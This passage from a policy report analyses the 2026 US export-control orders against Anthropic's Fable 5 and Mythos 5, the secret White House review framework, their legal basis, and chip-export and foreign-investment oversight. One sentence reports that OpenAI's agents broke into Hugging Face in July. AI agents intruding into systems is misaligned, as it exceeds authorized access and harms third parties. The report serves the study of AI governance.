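| Fable 5 | Required a license for foreign nationals, June 12 | No customers | Controls lifted June 30; public access restored July 1 |
| Mythos 5 | Required a license for foreign nationals, June 12 | No customers at first; more than 100 US institutions approved June 26 | Controls lifted June 30; access still limited to selected organizations |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch | About 20 companies at first, from June 26 | Public launch set for July 9 |

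OpenAI's customers suffered much less than Anthropic's, because they had to wait for a new product, while Anthropic's customers lost one they had already started to use. This favors review before release over an emergency order afterwards, at least where officials can find the problem in advance. The government helped test Fable 5 but did not find the technique that Amazon later discovered.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

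A White House official announced on August 3 that the framework required by the June order was complete. The next day, officials went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The public has not seen the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. Even they had to rely largely on memory, because officials did not let them scan or photograph the document, according to a later Axios *Scoop* (2026). Asked about the secrecy, an official said the White House did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

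The threshold for covered models is classified, and there is a reasonable case for that, since attackers might learn from it which capabilities the NSA fears most. But the government could publish the framework, which is a procedure, without revealing the threshold. CFIUS, for example, keeps companies' filings confidential but publishes its rules and timetable, so a company considering a deal knows what to expect.

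Secrecy was hardest on companies that had not been briefed. They might have to decide whether to join a process without knowing its terms, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI developers objected. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the text.

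People who attended have disclosed some of the contents. The framework exempts open-weight models, though officials told the companies they were considering whether to include them, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. If the aim is to catch dangers before release, the exemption is hard to defend, because a developer cannot recall published weights. The exemption also leaves out the Chinese developers that publish their models openly. The framework also has no process for reporting incidents to the public, an omission that drew more attention after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

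It is also unclear who runs the process. The White House had not put any one department or official in charge, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work together. CFIUS, by contrast, has nine voting members, but a company deals mainly with the Treasury and whichever agency the Treasury has picked to lead the case.

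On October 13, when the framework was still unpublished, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it: which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

Developers have released more powerful models since. By early September OpenAI had released Astra, the first of its models to reach the company's highest level of cyber risk. Anthropic has offered two newer versions of Mythos only to organizations that it has vetted through its own verification programs, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework affected any of these releases, because the June order does not require the government to announce which models it has reviewed or found to be covered.

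### Voluntary or not?

Conner, of the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together did. The government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early, and tells the company when it can go on general sale. Companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

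The administration denies that companies need its permission to release models. After the report of a green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the disclaimer in the June order and said that any testing or meetings were voluntary.

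The official's answer describes the framework correctly, but it does not fit the Anthropic case, where the company needed a license in the ordinary legal sense. OpenAI's case falls in between. No rule required it to wait, but the request came within two weeks of the order to Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that a limited preview was the best way to reach a wide release quickly. That reasoning makes sense only if the government could have caused a longer delay.

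Most CFIUS filing is voluntary in a similar way, since a company that doesn't file risks an order to undo its deal. An implicit threat does not by itself make the AI process illegitimate. However, a law limits the threat to companies under CFIUS through required findings, deadlines and a safe harbor, and AI developers have no such law to protect them.

The choice of trusted partners shows why those limits matter. An organization that gets a powerful model early can fix its systems before attackers have the same tool, and it may gain an advantage over its competitors. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving only one political party early access shortly before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but secret criteria would make it hard to detect.

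Some observers saw the June order as retaliation against Anthropic. The Pentagon had earlier labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The order may equally have been an honest response to Amazon's report, and the Center for American Progress itself accepts that it may have been legitimate. Written findings would not have settled the argument, but they would have let people check the basis for the order.

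### How much a committee could learn from this

The most useful evidence is that officials and developers found several conditions short of a ban that they could place on a release: a list of approved users, a new safeguard against a particular technique, and promises to report misuse. In each case, they reached agreement in about two weeks. A committee could try the same conditions before ordering a developer to withdraw a model from all users. However, the conditions all depend on hosted access, so a committee could not use them once a developer had published its weights.

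The cases provide much less evidence about joint decisions. Officials from the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House were involved, but Lutnick signed the letters to Anthropic, and there is no public record of a vote or of any department's objection. Nobody can tell whether a committee would have stopped him, delayed him or agreed with him. The speed of the talks is also weak evidence of how a committee would perform with many models to review, because senior officials gave one company's problem daily attention.

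It is also unclear whether either intervention made anyone safer. Restricting access may have given defenders time to repair their systems, but it also took the models away from some of those defenders. Answering the question would require knowing what attackers could have done with these models but not with others, and the government has not published its view on this.

Both developers also cooperated. OpenAI accepted a request it disliked, and Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was wrong and negotiated in the meantime. Both had staff to send to Washington, and both were preparing to go public, which gave them a strong reason to avoid a long fight with the government. A small developer, or one determined to publish its weights, might be less cooperative.

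## What law would a review rest on, and who could challenge its decisions?

If a developer refused to cooperate and sued, the government would have to show a court which law let it hold back a model. No existing law clearly does. The government has a good claim to control the export of model weights and a disputed claim to control foreigners' use of a hosted model. It has almost no legal basis for stopping an American company from serving American customers. A review with a dependable power to block releases would need a new statute.

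Of the existing laws, the CFIUS statute is the least promising basis for a review because it requires a foreign buyer, and the committee has respected that limit. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) notes that CFIUS found it had no jurisdiction over Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter because Musk is a US citizen, even though a Saudi prince was among the investors. The committee also cannot review a foreign company that starts an American business from scratch.

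### The grounds for the June order

The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department require a license before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, and nobody has to be buying a company. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited two grounds:

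- A section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- A regulation that lets officials tell a company it needs a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the order poorly because the order covered foreigners from every country, including allies. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it knew of no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on that ground.

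The first ground is not limited to a list of countries, but it still requires a controlled technology and an export, and both are in doubt. The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name the item. What counts as an export matters more, because it affects every company that offers hosted access.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

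Commerce treated foreign use of Fable 5 as an export, even though the model's weights stayed on servers in the United States. A programmer in Toronto who sent the model a question would receive an export, and so would a Canadian programmer living in San Francisco. The second case falls under the rule on "deemed exports", which counts releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country.

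*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called model weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, possibly including the people it needed to fix the problem.

Commerce's past statements weaken the case for treating customers' access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies still rely on these opinions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that a 2016 rule also excludes potential access to a technology from what counts as a "release" of it. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, design or code.

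In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access to restricted technology. Critics of the June order see this as a sign that the department did not already have that power, though Congress sometimes legislates just to settle a doubt. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, said the letter was so badly drafted that it might not cover chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

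Commerce has two possible replies. One is that access to a model amounts to a transfer of the technology if a rival can copy the model's abilities through distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review responded with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

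The other reply is that the model's answers are themselves technology. Working attack code, for example, might be information necessary to develop a cyber weapon that the regulations already cover. This avoids the dispute over release, because the user receives the answer. Rozenshtein thought the argument plausible, but it supports controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. To justify the ban, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, which the company disputed.

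The second reply seems better. It would give a review body a useful power to demand stronger safeguards and block foreigners' access until the developer added them, but no power to block Americans' access. The June order blocked Americans too, only because Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect this information. The next such order may therefore leave American customers with access.

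### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, a President can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so hosting may be less of an obstacle under this act than under export law. But Congress barred Presidents from using the act to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. Harvard Law Review said this exception arguably covers Fable and its answers. A court might protect some answers and not others, since an essay written by a model is much more like a book than attack code is.

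An existing emergency order on information technology would not help much either, because it was designed to keep risky foreign products out of the United States. A President could declare a new emergency, but the act would still require a foreign interest, and it gives no obvious power over an American company's sales to Americans.

The Defense Production Act does apply to purely American business. According to Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), its main provisions let the government give its own defense orders priority, pay companies to make critical goods, and collect information from industry. President Biden used the act in 2023 to require AI model testing, but President Trump revoked that order in 2025. Ball and Frazier doubted that the government could use the act to force a company to hand over a model for vetting. A power to forbid a release would be even harder to find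 in the act. The CFIUS law is itself a section of the act, which suggests that when Congress wanted to let the government block transactions, it did so explicitly and specified findings and deadlines.

Without legislation, Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, expected the government to go on relying on "ad hoc legal contortions".

### Agreements, and the threat behind them

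Agencies can review models without a new law if developers consent. Ball and Frazier proposed that developers give CAISI two or three weeks with a model before its general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber risk, the government's cybersecurity agency could help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. The agency could pay for this from an existing emergency fund, provided the agency's director judged that a significant incident was imminent.

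A voluntary review gives defenders time, but the government cannot enforce it against a developer that withdraws. HSF Kramer described the arrangement that followed Trump's June executive order as a voluntary review backed by the threat of export controls. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the action against Anthropic the preclearance that the order had disclaimed. Both descriptions hold only if companies believe the threat. If a court had ruled that using a hosted model is not an export, a developer would have had much less reason to accept officials' requests.

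### The Legion LegalTech case

A court nearly had the chance to rule on the order. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington, DC. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

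MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion alleged Commerce had gone beyond what the export control act, the emergency powers act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, allow. Legion also argued that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and raised the exception for informational materials.

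The export control act would have made the procedural claim difficult, because it exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual right to judicial review. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had acted entirely outside the export control act or had violated the Constitution.

A challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. In February 2026, the Court ruled that the emergency powers act does not let a President impose tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The power to decide who may use the leading AI models is arguably as significant. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power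 Over AI Models* (2026) described the June order as expanding technology-transfer law to "the mere usage" of models.

The government could have argued that the order looked more like a harsh licensing decision than a new system of regulation, because it concerned two models from one company and lasted less than three weeks. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case, has argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. These arguments would be much weaker if Commerce used the same two grounds to run a permanent review of every frontier model.

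The government had not responded to the suit when The Next Web reported on it a day later. In public, officials argued about the facts rather than the statutes. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to either fix the flaw in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model.

Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said the suit had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). That question remains open, and Commerce can still use the same reading of the law against another developer.

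### Publishing weights and the First Amendment

Model weights are the easiest thing to classify as technology, but the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that open-weight models have so far not needed export licenses, since nobody can contain them after publication. Existing law is therefore weakest for open-weight releases, the only kind that a developer cannot take back.

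Congress could close the gap by requiring clearance before publication, but that law would face a free-speech challenge. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a controlled export, and people could need a license to publish it online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, helped challenge these rules, and courts recognized that code can be speech under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which require people to get the government's permission before they speak. EFF sees the same dangers in restrictions on AI models.

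It is unclear how far the encryption cases would protect weights. Programmers can read source code and learn from it, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way, so a court might see weights as more like a machine part than a message. But researchers do study weights, and many publish them to share their findings.

The government can also consider what code does, even when the code is protected as speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. A clearance law would be much easier for Congress to defend if it covered only models that had shown a specific dangerous ability in testing than if it made every developer of a large model wait for permission.

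### What a court could review

Even a well-drafted statute might leave a developer with little to appeal. Under the CFIUS law, no court can review the President's decision to block a deal or the findings behind it. Challenges to the committee's actions can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC.

That court set a minimum standard of fairness in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area without first filing with CFIUS. President Obama ordered it to sell them in 2012. The judges would not review his judgment of the security risk, but they ruled that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. The government should have told the company what it planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence, and given it a chance to respond. Ralls did not lose these rights by failing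 to file. The company later settled with the government.

A developer owns its model, just as Ralls owned its wind farms, so it could reasonably expect the same minimum process. Anthropic complained that the government gave it no specific details of its concern, and according to HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. The government might reply that in an emergency it can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, which courts sometimes allow. A customer like Legion would be in a weaker position because it has only a contract to use someone else's model.

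Copying the CFIUS limits on court review would be a mistake. Presidents have blocked only eleven deals under the CFIUS law, all involving foreign buyers. A review of model releases would regularly determine whether American companies could sell their own products, and sometimes whether they could publish their work. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

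Courts are also slow. Ralls waited almost two years for its ruling, and by then a frontier model would be long out of date. Anthropic negotiated and had its models back in less than three weeks, and HSF Kramer concluded that cooperation may work better than litigation. For most developers, a quick appeal to another official would be more useful than a lawsuit, although the possibility of a lawsuit might make that official more careful.

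### Favors and punishments

Slow or limited court review matters more if a President might misuse the power. The Center for American Progress imagined a President who holds back one company's model while clearing the model of a competitor in which his family has invested. It also feared that officials might secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics before allowing its release.

Critics already suspect that the government singled out Anthropic. Rozenshtein wrote that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting the company in court, publicly celebrated the order. Neither fact proves retaliation, since Amazon's report concerned Fable and not its competitors. But the government would be much more credible if it applied the same test to every comparable model.

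The Constitution offers some protection, because officials may not punish a company for its speech, even by using a power they legally hold. EFF made that argument about the Pentagon's earlier sanctions on Anthropic, which a court blocked with a preliminary injunction. Anthropic could cite a long public dispute as evidence of motive. A developer would have much more trouble proving motive if officials delayed its release without giving reasons.

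A committee would somewhat reduce the influence of one official's grudge, because several departments would have to agree and record their reasons. In June a single cabinet secretary could order the restrictions, although the Brennan Center noted that Trump's executive order had given Commerce only a consultative role in designing the cyber test. A committee would offer less protection against a President's grudge, because the President appoints the heads of all those departments and can dismiss them. Fixed criteria and outside evidence would protect against that better than extra votes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar days before the order. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models after a third-party assessment, with safeguards against favoritism.

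### Published rules, secrecy and speed

On August 3, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly sent nine questions to three cabinet secretaries and three White House officials and requested answers within 30 days. In their letter, published by Schiff's office (2026), they asked which laws the administration would rely on, which officials made the decisions, and how a company could rebut the evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated flaw in a model's safeguards from a capability too dangerous to release.

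The senators asked what law supports the changes to a model that officials request informally under the voluntary system when a company could face an export control or other penalty. They also asked how the government records those requests. Without a record, neither Congress nor a court can check what a company agreed to or why.

Two days later, De Mooy (2026) argued in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers, customers and members of Congress should all be able to answer five questions about whatever framework the administration adopted. The table applies these questions to CFIUS and to the model reviews of 2026.

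| De Mooy's question | CFIUS | Model reviews in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Published law and regulations define it | A classified cyber threshold |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Fixed stages, though refiling restarts the clock | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access; no published consequence for overrunning |
| Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria? | Seldom arises, since most cases concern a single buyer | Developer and government choose partners; no published criteria |
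| How can a company contest a decision? | It can see and answer unclassified evidence; courts cannot review the President's findings | No published procedure |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Annual statistics and the President's orders | No required announcement |

CFIUS does better on almost every point, but De Mooy would ask for more than it offers. Under De Mooy's proposal, a model's release would go ahead by default when the deadline passed, unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. Every decision would come with a written explanation, and the developer could appeal to a different authority.

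De Mooy does not object to the review itself or to all of its secrecy. The government has good reasons to keep some information from the public. If it published the technique that Amazon found, attackers could try it, and developers need to know that their trade secrets are safe before they hand over a model. But she points out that export regulations have long set public thresholds for encryption strength and chip performance, while the assessment methods stayed classified.

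Officials also have a case for acting quickly. A normal regulation needs public notice and comment, which can take months, while a dangerous flaw in a model can be exploited the day someone finds it. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official said the administration had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after spending hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. If the officials were right about the danger, a week of hearings would have let attackers use Fable for another week.

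Even when an urgent danger justifies acting before a hearing, officials should still hold one afterward. Congress could let officials immediately suspend hosted access for a few days, but require them to give written reasons and hold a hearing before extending the suspension. Suspension would not work for open weights once they are published, so officials would have to raise any objection before then.

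## Which foreign compute deals and lab partnerships would a review reach?

Export law fits chips much better than model releases because chips are physical objects that cross borders. Since 2022, the Commerce Department has required licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and other departments help it review the applications. A CFIUS-style review of those sales would duplicate much of that work. It would add more to the oversight of large projects in friendly countries, which often need no license, and of partnerships in which no foreigner buys a stake in an American company.

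| Arrangement | Main existing review | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold abroad | Export license | Sales to most allied countries; smuggling |
| Chips rented remotely | Since November 2026, an export license for overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Smaller rentals; apparently, chips in American data centers |
| US-backed data center abroad | Export license for the chips, sometimes with an agreement between governments | Projects in countries or by companies that need no license |
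| Foreign stake in a US lab | CFIUS | Passive stakes |
| Partnership that gives no foreigner a stake in a US company | Export license, if controlled technology changes hands | Most hosted services and published research |

### Chips sold abroad

A company that wants to ship controlled chips applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office. Under a 1995 executive order, BIS sends the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, a committee of officials from the four departments discusses the case, and its chair, who works for Commerce, decides. A department that objects can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President. The panel and the board decide by majority vote. The whole process should take at most 90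 days, not counting some delays, such as waiting for the applicant's answers.

Export licensing is already an interagency review by these four departments, all of which sit on CFIUS. But Commerce has more control over licensing than the Treasury has over CFIUS, because a Commerce official decides unless another department appeals. The Treasury has no regular role in licensing.

The reviewers can also set conditions. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then set the terms for applications. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the applicant must list remote users based in China, Russia and several other countries. BIS and the reviewing agencies then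 decide. The computing power exported also may not exceed half of what the applicant ships to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. These terms resemble a CFIUS mitigation agreement, except that every applicant can read them in advance.

The larger gap is in which sales need a license. In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to require licenses for advanced chips worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule, which also created a new control on the weights of closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Eighteen close allies got broad exemptions. Most other countries could import only a limited amount of computing power, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out.

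The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but did not formally repeal it until November 2026, and the delay caused confusion. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia had apparently been able to buy servers full of Nvidia's best chips for months (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026 saying that such sales needed a license. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), that requirement dated from 2023 and had never lapsed. Both accounts may be right, since officials seem to have stopped enforcing the requirement, which would have made it easier for the sales to go ahead.

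In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule. But in November BIS added a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. The requirement still does not cover Japan or most European allies, so a French company could fill a large data center with Nvidia chips without any American agency reviewing the deal.

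Licensing also depends on honest applicants. Feith cited an independent estimate that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China. A new review committee would not stop people who never file. The Chip Security Act, a bill Feith supports, would address smuggling more directly by requiring chipmakers to build in ways to detect diversion.

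Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would require Commerce to notify Congress, and certify certain facts to it, before approving sensitive chip sales to adversaries. The House version would give lawmakers 30 days to review a license and potentially block it, much as they can with arms sales. Congress has never stopped an arms sale by passing a resolution against it, because the President can veto the resolution. The bill's main effect would probably be to make Commerce explain its decisions.

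### Chips rented remotely

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department had held that remote use is not an export, and that position covered rented computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Lawyers cited the same position against the June order on Anthropic.

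The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, avoids that dispute by controlling shipments of chips instead of the rental of computing power. A supplier now needs a license to ship advanced chips to an overseas data center if it knows the center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Reviewers decide license applications case by case.

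The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. This is low, since the leading developers train models on tens of thousands of chips or more. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers count together if a network lets them work as one.

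The rule also covers changes after the sale. If a data center in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner needs a license for the new use. A center that was already serving such customers has until mid-February 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Here export control does better than CFIUS, which normally cannot reopen a deal because circumstances have changed. The rule may be hard to enforce, however. BIS would have to find out what a foreign company's customers are doing, and Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's assertions about past arrangements open to challenge.

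The rule restricts shipments to overseas data centers, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, an arrangement Feith had warned about. A customer might also avoid the rule by splitting its work among several unconnected centers, although that would make it harder to train a single large model. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, and an outsider may struggle to tell whether a Chinese company is using its chips only for that purpose. The Remote Access Security Act would cover remote access itself.

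The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This is unusual, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen another BIS rule like it, Stan reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The announcement does not explain the arrangement, but it shows that a President can bring the Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, into chip policy without creating a new committee.

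### A data center in Abu Dhabi

The largest foreign compute deal so far is a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE), that would use five gigawatts of power, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of the first one-gigawatt phase in May 2025. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate a cluster there called Stargate UAE. Its first 200 megawatts were expected to start running in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

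CFIUS has no role in the campus, because no foreigner is buying an American business. The American government has influenced the project mainly by controlling chip exports. In May 2025, the United States and the UAE signed a framework under which the UAE promised to protect American technology and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as its own. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

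In July 2026, BIS exempted a list of UAE government agencies and approved companies from case-by-case licensing for advanced chips. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) applies the exemption only if everyone who will use the chips is also on the list. The approved companies include G42 and its cloud company Core42, as well as American firms such as Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). Other buyers in the UAE still need licenses.

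The approval of the two Emirati companies expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS extends it, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. They must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not say what becoming a U.S. company means. G42 could move its headquarters, sell a majority of its shares to Americans, or just set up a company in Delaware, and those steps would have very different effects on who controls the chips.

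Critics have doubted whether G42 deserved this trust. Smith and Burack (2025) wrote in *Trump Must Protect American AI From China*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the company had deep ties to two blacklisted Chinese firms, Huawei and the genetics company BGI. They did not oppose the Gulf sales but wanted strong security conditions. G42 had said in 2024 that it was cutting its Chinese ties. Officials have not published the evidence that persuaded them to trust the company.

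In one sentence of the July rule, BIS also promises to "favorably review" chip license applications involving MGX, an investment firm backed by the UAE government. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify. Nothing shows that the investment influenced the rule, but BIS gave no specific reason for favoring MGX. A committee required to produce written findings would have had to record a reason, even if it didn't publish it.

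The government still has some control over the campus. Approved companies must follow export rules on how people use the chips, including the remote-access rule, so G42 would need a license to rent more than a small part of the campus to a Chinese company.

The weights of American models are less well protected. If OpenAI serves customers from Abu Dhabi, it will presumably have to store its weights there. When BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule in November, it also deleted the export category for closed model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. Commerce can still demand a license by letter, as it did from Anthropic in June, but no standing rule specifically requires one for moving the weights to an approved company's servers.

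A CFIUS-style review would suit this deal better than it suits a model release. The customer is known, so intelligence agencies could investigate its owners and foreign ties. Reviewers could inspect the site and set terms for its security. They could also consider the chips, the weights and the Emirati investment together, which no single review does now.

### A foreign stake in an American lab

Foreign governments have become important investors in AI developers. In February 2026, GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic, and MGX was another of the main investors. By November, Gulf funds were reportedly in talks to join a $20 to $30 billion round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

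CFIUS is the obvious body to review such stakes, but the amount of money does not determine whether it can. Congress extended the committee's reach to minority stakes in 2018 because of Chinese venture capital. It targeted investors with an active role in a business and left out purely passive ones, according to *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (Kilcrease, 2023). An investor counts as active if it gets a board seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology. CFIUS may therefore be able to review a fund's tiny stake if it comes with a board observer seat, but may not be able to review an investment of billions without such rights.

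Anthropic's February round valued the company at $380 billion, so an investment of $1 billion bought less than 0.3 percent of it. Few funds will come close to control at that price. Investors could still have influence without control, because a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars every year has reason to keep its largest backers happy. The legal test is based on an investor's formal rights and would not cover this kind of influence.

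The business must also be a type the law covers, such as one with critical technology, which export-control lists mostly define. The Diffusion Rule's category for closed weights would probably have made the leading labs qualify automatically. Now that the category is gone, a lab may still qualify through other controlled technology or the personal data it holds, but its lawyers have more room to argue that it does not.

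Export rules also affect who must file with CFIUS. An investor generally must file if the company's critical technology would need a license for export to that investor. Morgan Lewis noted that the July 2026 rule could exempt the UAE government from some of these filings, because that government can now receive many controlled items under a special exception. The exemption would not extend to G42 or to state-owned corporations. Easing a chip control may therefore also reduce the advance notice CFIUS gets of investments, perhaps unintentionally.

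Chris Pilkerton, who runs the CFIUS process at the Treasury, said in June that AI was "top of mind" and that his staff were also looking at data centers, according to MLex (2026). Because CFIUS keeps filings confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether it reviewed the Gulf and Singaporean stakes or what conditions it set.

### Partnerships without a foreign buyer

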